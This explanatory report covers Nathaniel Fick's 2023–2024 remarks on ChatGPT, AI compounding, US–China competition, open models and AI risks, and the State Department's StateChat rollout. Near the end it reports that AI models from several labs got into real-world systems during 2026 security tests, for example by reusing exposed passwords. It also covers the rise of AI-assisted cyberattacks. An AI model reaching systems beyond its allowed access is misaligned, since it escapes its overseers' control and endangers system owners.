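# Nathaniel Fick on ChatGPT and the geopolitics of generative AI, 2023–2024

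## Fick's office and his test of ChatGPT, December 2022 to February 2023

Nathaniel Fick was the first United States Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy. He served from 21 September 2022 to 20 January 2025, according to *Nate Fick*, a short biography from OODA Loop. Ten weeks into his term, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code) widely known. Fick spoke publicly about the technology for the next two years. He argued that an early lead in AI grows, warned of dangers, and took the subject into American diplomacy. In an early and much-repeated remark, he said he had tried ChatGPT on a piece of his own work.

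Fick came to the post from the software business. According to Bowdoin College's *A Conversation with Ambassador Nathaniel C. Fick*, he served as a Marine infantry and reconnaissance officer in Afghanistan and Iraq and ran the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, from 2009 to 2012. In 2012 he became chief executive of Endgame, a cybersecurity software company, and stayed until a larger firm, Elastic, bought it in 2019. That background made him more likely than most ambassadors to try a new product himself, but it did not make him a specialist in machine learning. His degrees are in classics, public administration and business.

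Fick led the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which opened in April 2022. On its first anniversary he described its remit to reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023). It covered cybersecurity, emerging technology and digital policy, by which he meant the cables, data centres, satellites and wireless networks that carry the internet across borders. Emerging technology included AI, quantum science and biotechnology. An office of digital freedom was meant to ground all of this work in rights and values. The bureau had 115 people and about 30 more to hire. Much of its early work had little to do with AI. Fick's first trip was to Bucharest, to gather votes for the American candidate to head the International Telecommunication Union, and the bureau also helped Albania recover from an Iranian cyberattack. The policy units listed in FCW's *U.S. cyberspace ambassador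 lays out technology’s role in geopolitical contests* dealt with cyberspace security, communications policy and digital freedom, and none had AI in its name.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that gives written answers within seconds to requests typed in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model builds an answer one word at a time, each time adding a word that is likely to follow the text so far. It learns the form of a speech or a press release from its training text, without anyone writing rules for it. BIDD's *‘I can be a bastard too’*, an essay on ChatGPT and diplomacy, gives the example of a model that is trained on a free online library of old books and can then produce a passable imitation of Shakespeare. ChatGPT makes errors because the model predicts likely text, which may be false.

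### The talking points

Fick described his test of ChatGPT on 2 February 2023 at the Washington offices of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute. The event page, *The Foreign Policy of Technology, with Ambassador Nate Fick*, lists the other speakers as the columnist David Ignatius and Karen Kornbluh, the fund's digital director. About 34 minutes into the recording, Fick mentioned a recent meeting in Spain of the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. He said he had used ChatGPT to write his talking points and compared them with the ones the department sent him. He called the two "qualitatively close enough to be scary". Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, gives the full wording and its place in the video.

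Fick did not name the meeting in that remark, but it appears to have been the OECD's digital ministerial, held in Gran Canaria from 13 to 15 December 2022 (OECD, 2022). He later told the Defense Writers Group that he had attended the OECD's digital ministerial in Spain. The programme, OECD's *Public session* (2022), lists him as a speaker in the opening session on the morning of 14 December, on a panel that afternoon and at the closing event the next day. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, exactly two weeks before his first session.

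It is unclear from the remark which session the talking points were for. This matters a little because opening remarks at a ministerial can be almost entirely general, while the afternoon panel launched a new declaration on government access to personal data. ChatGPT could not have learned the published text in training because the model predated the declaration. Unless Fick pasted in a draft, ChatGPT could only have written about privacy in general terms.

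No other account by Fick of using such a tool has turned up, though an interview may contain one. Neither FCW's report of the February event nor Nextgov/FCW's *US Cyber Diplomat Calls for Bolstering American Advantage in Global Tech Policy* mentions ChatGPT. The reporters evidently thought Ukraine and technology alliances were more newsworthy.

### How the remark changed in retelling

An altered version of the anecdote appeared in *Foreign Policy* in March 2023. In *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy*, an article about what AI could do for peace talks, Andrew Moore (2023) wrote that Fick had "recently quipped" that briefings generated by ChatGPT were now "qualitatively close enough" to those his staff prepared. Moore had worked on the American team that negotiated the Iran nuclear deal.

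The retelling changed talking points to briefings, turned a single comparison into a general statement about what ChatGPT could now do, and dropped the word "scary". Without that word, "close enough" reads as "good enough", a judgment Fick had not made.

Of these changes, replacing talking points with briefings distorts the meaning most. Talking points are what an official says to other people, often in public. Officials use a briefing to learn what is going on and what the other side wants, and a mistake in it can lead to a bad decision. The change suited Moore's next point, a prediction that AI would search and summarise faster than a team of people and so prepare diplomats better for negotiations. Fick's test does not support that prediction, because he asked for words to say on a subject he already knew.

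In a December 2025 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin restored both the talking points and the word "scary" to the story. He dates the experience loosely to 2023, when Fick spoke of it, but the meeting was in December 2022. He pairs the anecdote with one from early 2023, when Kyrgyzstan's prime minister, Akylbek Japarov, admitted after a keynote at a technology forum in Almaty that an AI model had written much of it. Japarov's case is closer to Fick's than Moore's briefings are, since Fick and Japarov were both dealing with text for a public platform.

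### What the test can show

The test is weak evidence about ChatGPT because one person tried one task and knew which draft came from the machine. A proper comparison would have hidden the origin of each draft and shown several pairs to several readers. Neither Fick's prompt nor the two sets of talking points appear to be public, so nobody else can judge how close the drafts were. Even a better method would not have shown whether they were close because ChatGPT's was good or because the department's was bland, and Fick's word "scary" could apply in either case.

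The bland reading is quite plausible given the genre. A writer in The Spectator Australia points out that condolences, congratulations and speeches at the opening of a cultural centre all need to be standard, with just enough of a personal touch not to insult anyone. A British diplomat in Washington told the same writer how much time ChatGPT could have saved over a career of "finding slightly different ways of saying the same damn thing". A model that predicts likely words should do well at this sort of text. This makes the result less impressive but not trivial, because foreign ministries pay skilled people to write such text every day.

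BIDD's essay raises the harder objection that much of diplomacy never appears in public, so a model trained on public documents learns only the visible part. What foreign ministries say in public differs from what they write internally. The American cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010, for example, contained frank and sometimes brutal assessments of other countries. A model trained on the public record before the leak would have reproduced the polite public statements instead. By this argument, ChatGPT should be near its best when drafting talking points for an open ministerial and near its worst when drafting a confidential briefing on another government's intentions. The objection is weaker for a system that a ministry connects to its own files.

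Other doubts concern how the tools affect the people who use them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation holds that an AI agent can report what every delegation said at a meeting but not what they meant, and that it cannot help build trust. Claims about what AI cannot do have often become outdated, and the one about meaning may too. The centre also raises a concern about accountability that does not depend on how good the systems get. Diplomats put their names on the cables they send, and institutions have to decide who is responsible when an AI-assisted analysis proves wrong.

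Experts convened from November 2023 for Carnegie Council's *Large Language Models (LLMs) & Diplomacy* worried about transparency, inequality, and "skill fade", the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Skill fade is directly relevant to Fick's anecdote because he could judge ChatGPT's draft by comparing it with the department's. If officers stop writing their own drafts, that comparison will no longer be possible.

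### The State Department's own use of generative AI

The department was cautious at first. It told staff in a 2023 cable that it was reviewing the security and privacy implications of generative AI. An official said its policy was "not to use" AI on sensitive but unclassified information, which includes evaluation and promotion records. Both statements appear in the Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence in Diplomacy*, which argues for wider use of AI.

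The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reported in its May issue that the public diplomacy section at the American embassy in Conakry, Guinea, was already using ChatGPT. In its November issue, The Foreign Service Journal (2023) described a demonstration of how the Conakry team worked. Staff had learned to treat anything ChatGPT produced as "a starting point" for the final draft. Another speaker at the event invited the audience to imagine a "StateGPT" that could analyse decades of the department's internal documents.

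In 2024 the department launched something similar but less ambitious, an internal chatbot called StateChat for drafting, translation, summaries and questions about the department's own rules. The case for it rested on the number of cables staff produced, which averaged 6,300 a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which is federal, put $18.2 million into the department's AI tools. Smith (2026) reports in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* that StateChat grew from 150 users in its first trial to 8,000 in its second and 23,000 by the end of its first quarter of full operation.

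The best available figure for 2025 is second-hand. 3L3C's *Agentic AI in Government*, a vendor's blog, repeats an estimate by Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, of 45,000 to 50,000 StateChat users among some 80,000 employees. FedScoop reported roughly 58,000 in April 2026, and by June the department counted more than 62,000, or over three-quarters of the workforce. A figure of 98% also circulates. According to MeriTalk, this is the share of diplomatic posts where StateChat is in use, so it does not measure how many people at each post use it or how often.

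The 2023 rule on sensitive material ended when the department cleared StateChat for sensitive but unclassified data, after a year-long security review. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) describes a June 2025 cable in which the department told staff that StateChat would help choose the members of the panels that decide promotions. This is a more consequential use than drafting talking points, though less so than judging candidates.

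The time StateChat saves is less certain than the number of people who have it. The Technology Modernization Fund estimates that users save an average of two hours a week. That is close to the 5.4% of working time that AI users reported saving in a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, which The Foreign Service Journal (2026) calls modest. But the fund also projects savings of nearly two million hours for 2026, which is only about 37 minutes a week for each of the 62,000 users. Presumably the two-hour average describes people who use StateChat regularly, and many of the 62,000 do not.

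The department's survey, from August and September 2025, has similar limits. Of the 2,706 employees who gave usable answers, 90% of the regular users said that StateChat saved them time, and 96% would recommend it. But employees chose whether to take part, which favours enthusiasts, and the department warns against drawing statistical inferences from the results. About 55,000 people have received training, but Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* cautions that familiarity does not necessarily mean confidence.

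The tool's quality can also change. After the president ordered agencies to cancel their contracts with the AI company Anthropic, the department moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, a summary of a news report, the change moved the end of the chatbot's training data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Losing that year of information makes the tool less useful to people who write about current events.

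This evidence supports the practical side of Fick's anecdote. A language model could do routine drafting, and tens of thousands of his former colleagues now have access to one. Headcounts and self-reported hours do not measure whether the drafts are as good as the ones they replace. Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the effort of checking them and poor links to the department's other systems. Fick had little checking to do in December 2022 because he had the department's own version in front of him.

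## Spring 2023: why Fick thought an early lead in AI would grow

Two months after he described his talking-points test, Fick was speaking of AI as a source of national power. On 12 April 2023, he told the Defense Writers Group that technological innovation "looks more like geography or demography" than like GDP or military capacity. A country's location and population size shape almost everything else it can do, and Fick thought the ability to innovate was coming to do the same, with economic output and military strength "increasingly downstream" of it.

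The comparison shows how basic he thought innovation was, but not how quickly a country can lose its edge. Coastlines and birth rates change slowly, while the lead in Fick's main example disappeared in about two decades. Wealth also helps countries innovate, since rich countries can pay for more laboratories and chips.

### The lost lead in wireless networks

Fick asked the reporters to imagine the same breakfast meeting in 1993. The United States, South Korea and Western Europe had Motorola, Lucent, Bell Labs, Nokia, Ericsson, Alcatel and Samsung, and together "what felt like an unassailable advantage" in wireless networks. Then the Chinese company Huawei overtook them. Fick said "we took our eye off the ball," and he blamed stolen intellectual property and Chinese subsidies, but also the failure of Western governments and companies to work together.

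He had explained the mechanism more fully on 14 March, in a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Advancing Cyber Diplomacy* (2023). Two decades of subsidies to Huawei, he said, squeezed its competitors' profit margins. The competitors cut their research budgets, their technology fell behind, and some went out of business. In this account, a disadvantage in telecommunications reduced companies' profits, which made the disadvantage worse, well before anyone made a similar argument about AI.

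Other writers support much of this, though they differ on how much to blame China. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argues in *How China's Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020) that Chinese policy contributed to the demise of Lucent and Canada's Nortel, and that without state help Huawei would have had a negligible market share even in China. CSET's *The Huawei Moment* puts more weight on Western companies' pursuit of short-term profits, which discouraged research in an industry whose product generations last 10 to 15 years. Huawei had state support, but it also spent heavily on its own research. An article in American Affairs mentions two other explanations, bad management and a natural shift of the American economy towards internet services, but rejects both and blames foreign industrial policy.

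Fick's account leaves out Huawei's own research, and his claim that the Chinese "basically ran the table" goes too far. In March he himself had named Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung as trusted suppliers still competing with Huawei. The example still supports his narrower point that a lead that feels permanent can be lost.

In March, Fick chose cloud computing as the present-day equivalent. The world's four largest providers were American, but he worried that disputes with Europe over privacy and the location of data could let untrusted vendors in. By April he was also applying the lesson to synthetic biology, telling the Defense Writers Group that the thought of China repeating the Huawei strategy in that field "gives me chills".

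### A capable AI system helps to build the next one

Matt Beinart of *Defense Daily* asked Fick whether AI was helping cyberattackers more than defenders. Fick did not answer that question and instead offered "the point of view that I'm advocating for", a phrase that suggests a personal position rather than settled administration policy. He said AI differs from every other emerging technology in "its generative quality". A great new firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network, does not help anyone build a better one, but "a capable AI system actually does enable an even more capable AI system". He argued that an early advantage therefore "compounds and becomes more unassailable", and that a country that starts behind may find the gap impossible to close.

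Fick used "generative" to mean that AI helps to produce better AI, not in the sense of "generative AI". This would matter just as much for a system that doesn't write text.

He gave no example of this happening. AI would probably do it by writing the code for training new models, producing material for them to learn from, or helping to design faster chips. He was also too quick to treat AI as unique. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so AI's generative quality may differ from that of older technologies mainly in degree.

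### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

An early lead in AI might not grow even if AI helps to build better AI. An example with numbers invented for this report shows what else Fick's claim requires. Country A starts with an AI capability of 100 and Country B with 80, so A's lead is 1.25 to 1.

| Assumption | A and B after one year | A and B after two years | Ratio after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
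| Each adds 10 a year | 110 and 90 | 120 and 100 | 1.20 |
| Each grows 50% a year | 150 and 120 | 225 and 180 | 1.25 |
| Growth rate is capability divided by 200 | 150 and 112 | 262.5 and 174.7 | 1.50 |
| The same, and B copies a quarter of the remaining gap each year | 150 and 121.5 | 262.5 and 212.1 | 1.24 |
| The same, and B copies half of the remaining gap each year | 150 and 131 | 262.5 and 239.7 | 1.10 |

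If both countries add a fixed amount, the lead shrinks in relative terms. If both grow by 50% a year, like two bank accounts earning the same interest rate, the ratio stays at 1.25, although the absolute gap widens from 20 to 45. The ratio rises only when the growth rate itself rises with capability, so Fick's argument depends on this kind of growth. If the annual growth rate equals capability divided by 200, for example, A grows by 50% in the first year and B by 40%, and the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.34 after one year and 1.50 after two.

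Copying can cancel the effect. If B closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year by imitating A, the ratio barely changes over the two years. If B closes half, the ratio falls to 1.10, even though A is still improving faster every year.

The example also shows why a lag in months is a poor test of compounding. Without copying, both countries follow the same growth curve, but B starts later. If growth is smooth rather than in yearly jumps, B stays the same number of months behind under all three growth rules, even when the gap in capability becomes large. The lag in months grows only if A has another advantage, such as more computing power.

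### Spread, norms and the drone analogy

Fick also said that the technology could not be taken back and that there was "a very limited ability to constrain the proliferation of these capabilities". This seems to conflict with his first claim, because if rivals can obtain the technology anyway, it is hard to see why they could never close the gap. Both claims can be true if the capabilities that spread are always somewhat older than the leader's, so that everyone improves while the leader stays ahead. But the size of the lead would then depend on how fast others copy, which Fick did not discuss.

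Fick concluded that the United States and its partners should set norms early. Norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, usually without legal force. Fick wanted norms that Americans would still be willing to live by once many other countries had the technology. He presented this as a consequence of AI's generative quality, but it follows more directly from the spread of AI, because a country sure of a permanent lead would have less reason to worry about rules that might later apply to its rivals' systems.

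Fick compared AI to drones. He said that around 2010, when the United States had a monopoly on drone technology, he had argued for norms that the country could accept once others had drones too. "You can argue whether we did that or not," he told the reporters. The moderator then said that the monopoly was gone and that nobody was in charge of defending American public places against drones. Fick responded more bluntly, calling the episode an "example of what not to do".

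The analogy is a good argument for acting before a technology spreads, but weaker evidence that norms would have restrained other countries. Earlier in the same meeting, Fick had said that America's adversaries "tend not to care very much about our norms", even ones they had endorsed. In the March talk, he answered this problem by saying that norms still give a government moral authority and a framework to build on. On that view, early norms for AI would mainly help allies act together.

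Fick also thought there was existing work to build on. He mentioned a White House blueprint on responsible AI, defence work on autonomous systems and discussions at the OECD. The difficulty was combining these efforts, because an agreement with more members has more legitimacy but usually takes longer and sometimes achieves less.

Two weeks later he made the argument at the RSA Conference, a large annual cybersecurity event in San Francisco. He was there from 24 to 27 April, before a G7 meeting of digital ministers, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Ambassador Fick's Travel to San Francisco and Japan* (2023). He spoke on 26 April, and MeriTalk reported that his bureau was "making bets" on AI, quantum science and biotechnology because diplomacy on them was "still relatively underdeveloped". He said democracies that respect rights should "act early and act together to set the rules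 of the road". In June he said the United States had less than a year to act, according to The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*.

MeriTalk's report of the panel does not mention ChatGPT, and Fick does not appear to have discussed it in any public recording or interview from the conference. Others there did discuss it. RSA Conference (2023) called ChatGPT a hot topic that year in its account of remarks by Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, who was concerned about hostile states abusing generative AI.

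### The gap between the United States and China

American developers have kept their lead since Fick spoke. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Other measures make the lead look small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), an account of Stanford's annual AI Index, put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The two figures are compatible because models released months apart can have similar scores.

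A seven-month gap is hard to call impossible to close, though China has not closed it. The gap may have widened recently. Parekh (2026) says in *AI*, a commentary from late November, that the American lead grew from between three and six months to nine. Nine months is still well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023, so this could be an ordinary fluctuation.

Parekh's explanation also differs from Fick's. Chinese companies had kept close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This last method, called distillation, is a direct form of the copying in the worked example. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three methods. If the lead now grows, obstacles to copying and to buying chips may explain it better than self-improvement does.

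Fick's claim about spread has held up well for the models themselves. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and nobody can recall the parameters once they are released. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In October 2025 they had put the lag at three months.

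Chips are easier to control, and the gap in chips is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and will have the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

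The difference in production is also large, which matters because a comparison of single sites could mislead if China spread its chips more thinly. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's shortage of advanced memory should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

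America's additional advantage in hardware could lengthen China's delay. It comes largely from American export controls, which Fick had mentioned in March as part of his "personal hypothesis" about a turn towards industrial policy. His remark about the limited ability to constrain AI was too general, because governments can restrict chips far more easily than published models. So far, though, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the most advanced models with much less hardware, which suggests that copying and efficient engineering have made up for much of the shortfall.

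A later form of the compounding argument is based on chips and does not assume that AI will improve itself. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, who wrote that an advantage in computing "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". This is closer to what happened with Huawei, where the lead compounded through money and market share.

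### How much AI speeds up AI research

Fick's own version of the argument depends on AI making AI research faster. Strong self-improvement should make progress accelerate, so the trend in capability tests this indirectly. *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026) lists estimates by the evaluation group METR of the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete half the time. It was about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by May 2026. Through 2025 the length grew by a factor of eight to ten each year, which is extremely fast but roughly constant. In the worked example, a constant growth rate leaves the ratio between two countries unchanged.

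Epoch AI's own capability index supports the same conclusion. Epoch reports that the best models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models improved by only 6. The pace increased once, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Fick's argument implies that progress should keep accelerating. The index has no natural zero, so it cannot show whether one country's capability is 1.25 or 1.5 times another's.

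Direct evidence of AI improving AI is easy to find now, but it was not in April 2023. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI has automated the writing and checking of code, a major part of AI research, and so speeds up everyone who works on it. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* describes a system that rewrote a piece of low-level chip code used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. The new code was over 15% better than the best human versions. Expert engineers thought its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method that came from original human research and cut the time of a standard training exercise by 21%.

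AI agents have done worse on open-ended questions, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports from two case studies. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the paper's authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected the results in both cases. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors already knew their own answers. Still, these failures are consistent with the successes on chip code, because AI already speeds up work that a computer can check quickly but is less reliable at deciding what to try.

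That could change soon. Google DeepMind has published thresholds for its models, including one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates about a 30% chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

Even then, the leader would gain a relative advantage only if its rivals lacked similar tools. A Chinese laboratory can already use an open-weight model as a research assistant, one that is about four months behind the best closed model by Epoch's figures. Compounding would favour the United States more if American companies kept their best research systems to themselves.

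## June 2023: the dangers Fick named and his call for quick rules

Fick's belief that AI would spread quickly also shaped his view of its dangers. He described these dangers on 21 June 2023 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in a conversation with Patrick Cronin, its Asia-Pacific security chair. The institute's podcast page for the event is titled *US Leadership in Tech Diplomacy*.

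Fick said that four American companies led in AI: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He then asked how soon "a fifth model that has that capability" would appear, either from a less trustworthy company or as open source. MeriTalk quotes his answer: "The best answer I can get is it's less than a year."

Fick's remark was a forecast about a model, apparently based on what others had told him, but The Record paraphrased it as a deadline of less than a year for the United States to set up rules. He added that "we don't have a lot of time", so he clearly wanted rules early, but he gave no date. He proposed voluntary commitments by the four companies as a fast first step.

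The "fifth model" combined two worries, that a less trustworthy company would make it and that it would be open sourced. Such a company still controls its own model, and governments can put pressure on it or on its chip suppliers, but nobody controls an open-weight model after its release. Fick said "open sourced", but publishing the trained parameters is enough to cause this problem, even if the developer keeps its training data and code secret.

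### 1945 and 1957

Fick stressed the urgency by saying, "If this is 1945, we don't have until 1957" to build some kind of regulatory structure. The first atomic bombs date from 1945. TheLATER year almost certainly refers to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, though neither news report quotes Fick naming it. The agency's founding treaty came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's *Statute*. OpenAI's founders had proposed a similar body for AI in May 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea nine days before Fick spoke. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* treats them as the most prominent supporters of this centralised approach.

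Governments started work on nuclear controls quickly, but disagreement took up much of the twelve-year delay. The United Nations set up an atomic energy commission in January 1946, and in June the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. President Truman signed a domestic atomic energy law that August. The Soviet Union rejected the U.S. proposal in December.

One explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues reach this conclusion in one of the 43 works on nuclear history's lessons for AI that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They also conclude that rivals will not think AI proposals fair if they lock in one country's lead. Two months earlier, Fick himself had argued that an early lead in AI compounds, and a rival who believed him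 would have good reason to distrust American rules.

Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. But rules need not cover all of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency for only the largest training runs, which would oversee five to ten companies.

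A more difficult objection is that inspectors can find uranium much more easily than software. Belfield proposes controlling the chips instead. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that this approach works only if the most capable models continue to need enormous computing power. It also does little about models that already exist. Hatz notes that releasing trained parameters has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware, so chip controls are weakest for the open version of Fick's fifth model.

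Governments agree less about the risks of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima, as critics also point out, but agreement about the danger did not produce a deal in 1946 either. Hatz replies more broadly that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches us something.

In November 2023, Fick returned to the problem of control, which he had raised in April. He told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, transcribed in *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), that controlling access to these technologies was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". If North Korea could build nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions, he said, sophisticated software would be a lot easier. This argument strengthens his case for hurrying but weakens the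 case that an agency like the IAEA would work.

### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

Fick said the near-term risk he was "most animated by" was disinformation and misinformation, particularly fake content spread fast enough to "flood the zone" in politics. The Record reported that, with the presidential election coming, he worried AI would make it harder than ever to separate truth from fiction.

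The best-known early case of the kind Fick feared came in January 2024. Two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Journalists exposed the calls almost at once, and federal regulators later fined the political consultant behind them $6 million.

Research on the year as a whole found less danger than Fick feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of election deepfakes around the world. They identified the purpose of each and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the cases (39 of 78) involved no intent to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, for example by ordinary editing or hiring an actor. The database included only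 cases that someone had noticed, and fake videos are easier to notice than fake comments.

OpenAI, one of Fick's four companies, has provided evidence that fills part of that gap. The 2025 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites an October 2024 report by OpenAI's Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman. According to the report, the company had stopped more than 20 deceptive operations that used its models that year and had seen none build a viral audience. OpenAI has an interest in that finding and could not see what people did with other companies' models.

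Fick's worry about truth and fiction also applies to real evidence, which politicians can dismiss as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Convincing fake videos could make such denials work against real video too.

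The 2024 results may not apply to later elections either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The experiments did not take place in a real campaign, but they suggest that a chatbot arguing with voters one at a time could matter more than the fake pictures people were looking for in 2024.

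### The fifth model arrives

Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model, four weeks after Fick spoke. It was clearly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In April 2024 Meta's Llama 3 scored higher than early versions of GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Llama 3.1, which roughly matched GPT-4 on standard tests, followed in July 2024, 13 months after Fick's remark. His "less than a year" was therefore right if judged by Chatbot Arena and about a month too short if judged by the stricter measure of standard tests, which is good for a forecast about AI.

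It is debatable whether Meta is less trustworthy than the other four, but Fick's description covered open models from any developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the last day of Fick's term, and let anyone download its parameters for free. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones.

The case for open models is strong. Outside researchers can study them directly, hospitals and ministries can run them on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, and smaller countries can avoid depending on a few foreign companies. The main objection is that users can remove a model's safety training at little cost. Supporters answer that open models should be judged by the risk they add to what people can already do with search engines and closed models. Fick's fear of open models did not become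 American policy. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency largely accepted the supporters' argument and recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

### Lethal uses

According to The Record, Fick worried "much more deeply" about the use of AI "in lethal terms" than about disinformation, citing autonomous weapons, biotechnology and, "to some extent", cybersecurity. But in January 2024, on the Tools and Weapons podcast episode *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024), he advised listeners to set aside both the most utopian and the most dire claims about AI.

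Fick told the Senate committee that lethal systems of any kind need a human in the loop. When a senator asked about inspection and enforcement, Fick called it exactly the right question and referred it to colleagues. Governments have not settled that question since. States have discussed banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest, but SIPRI reported in 2025 that they had not decided which weapons belonged in each group.

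In the United States, the question became a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, one of the companies Fick trusted. Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* discusses this dispute, which was over Anthropic's restrictions on how the military could use its models, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It reversed the arrangement Fick had wanted, in which governments set limits on companies.

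Biotechnology is the clearest example of why an open model might be more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A company can keep such safeguards in place on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that anyone can download and alter.

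### AI in cyberattacks

Fick listed cybersecurity last, and with a qualification, but by late 2026 it was the danger with the clearest evidence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that by 22 September attacks had still not risen the way software fixes had.

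Two months later that had changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using security-testing software in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. The agency said the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no tools that a typical attacker lacked, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency published no count, so the size of the increase is unclear.

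The agency attributed the lower costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's closed model without permission. The open models are close to what Fick feared from a fifth model. The resellers complicate his argument, because they also give attackers access to closed models, which restricting open models would not have prevented.

Developers Fick trusted also had trouble controlling their models. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Three of the four companies were on Fick's trusted list. He had asked who would build a dangerous model and whether they would publish it, but these incidents happened during testing meant to make models safe.

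The point about old weaknesses may soon need revising. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, and they had to find their own way in because it contained no deliberately planted flaw.

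### AI for safer software

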